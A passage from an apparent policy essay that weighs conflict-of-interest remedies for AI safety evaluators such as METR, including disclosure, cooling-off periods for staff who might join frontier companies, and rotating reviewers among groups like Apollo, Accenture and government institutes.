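Disclosure takes little effort, and evaluators could adopt the 48-month rule at once. The rule would cover nearly everything since ChatGPT's release, so many reviewers would have something to declare, but declaring an interest doesn't disqualify anyone. The cardiologists' version of recusal also suits a small field because it keeps the expert in the room. METR would find it harder to apply if friendships counted, since its leaders might have to step aside along with junior staff. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts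 publicly, which would cost little and wouldn't require the accountants to understand AI.

A cooling-off period would have a bigger drawback. Frontier companies pay far more than non-profits, so some researchers would refuse to become evaluators if it ruled out those jobs for a year. It would still be reasonable for the six people at Anthropic and the lead assessors at OpenAI, who learn the most and have the most to offer a future employer. Anyone already discussing a job should leave the assessment.

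Rotating reviewers would help least at present. Replacing METR with Apollo would bring in new people who mostly know the same colleagues and have read the same papers. Accenture comes from outside the circle, but it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms. Government institutes don't depend on the companies for money, though they also recruit from the AI safety field.
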